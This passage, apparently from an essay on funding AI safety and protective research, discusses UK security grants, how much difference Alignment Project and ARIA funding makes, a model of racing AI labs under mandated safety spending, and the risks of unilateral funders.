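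Much larger sums go to security. In October 2026 the British government assigned £415 million to four security programmes, including £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. Governments find it easier to justify paying for defences against hackers and diseases, which existing departments already handle.

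### Whether the money changed anything

A grant speeds up protection only if the work would otherwise have happened later or not at all. Suppose a project costs £450,000, about the average in the Alignment Project, and there is a 60% chance that someone else would have funded it at the same time. On average, the funder then pays £1.125 million for each project that would not otherwise have been funded by then.

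ARIA is a rare example of a funder acting on this. It had planned to pay a team to train specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme, but cancelled the competition for that funding in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. ARIA moved £18 million, about 30% of the budget, into tools for checking proofs.

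That decision probably avoided some waste, but it doesn't show that the tools need public money. Dalrymple says AI companies are eager to train their next models on hard tasks of this kind, so they might have paid for some of the tools themselves. He regards their interest as a benefit because better models would make the tools more useful, but training on these tasks would also be a spillover into capabilities.

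The Alignment Project could measure the effect of its grants by following applicants who just missed a grant as well as those who just received one, much as economists have done with American medical research. If most of the rejected teams did the same work anyway, the grants added little. With about 60 projects, the comparison would be rough. It also would not show whether companies that contribute to a public fund spend less on their own safety research as a result.

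### Making developers pay

Requiring companies to spend on safety removes the need to find a willing donor, but companies may respond by racing harder. Gan tests this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using the model of three racing laboratories described earlier. The "prize" in the title is commercial leadership, which the market already offers to whoever gets ahead.

In Gan's model, a regulator that raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The risk would fall to about 46% if nothing else about the race changed, but the laboratories respond by raising their share of compute for capability research from 50% to 75%. The model probably exaggerates this response, because it leaves the laboratories no compute for customers and Gan omits the revenue that real companies would lose.

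Weakening the contest for leadership could reduce the risk slightly more than the duty would. If a month's lead improved a laboratory's odds of winning half as much, the risk would fall to 49% with no extra safety spending. In the model, publishing every capability finding immediately would remove the contest. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would learn from whatever they released. A government might weaken the contest a little by dividing its AI contracts among several companies instead of giving them all to the leader.

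In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model they race as hard as before. Auditors could still make a requirement to spend on safety research more effective by checking that the work a company counts as safety research really is.

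### When one funder is enough

Sandberg points out that protective work needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of recognising the value of an unusual project, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 89%. Sandberg also notes that new funding creates excitement, whereas threats to cut existing research usually meet strong resistance.

The same freedom lets one mistaken funder start something harmful. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a protective one, the chance that at least one funds it is about 40%. Requiring a second funder to agree would cut that to about 9%, but would also cut the good project's chance of funding from 89% to 62%. These figures assume the funders judge independently. If they all rely on the same advisers, requiring a second funder adds much less protection.

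For most projects, the benefits of requiring a second approval don't justify the drawbacks. A funder that buys unnecessary air filters wastes some money but can stop buying them. A funder should seek a second opinion before paying for work that nobody can undo, such as publishing a method for making viruses more dangerous in the hope that vaccine developers will use it first.
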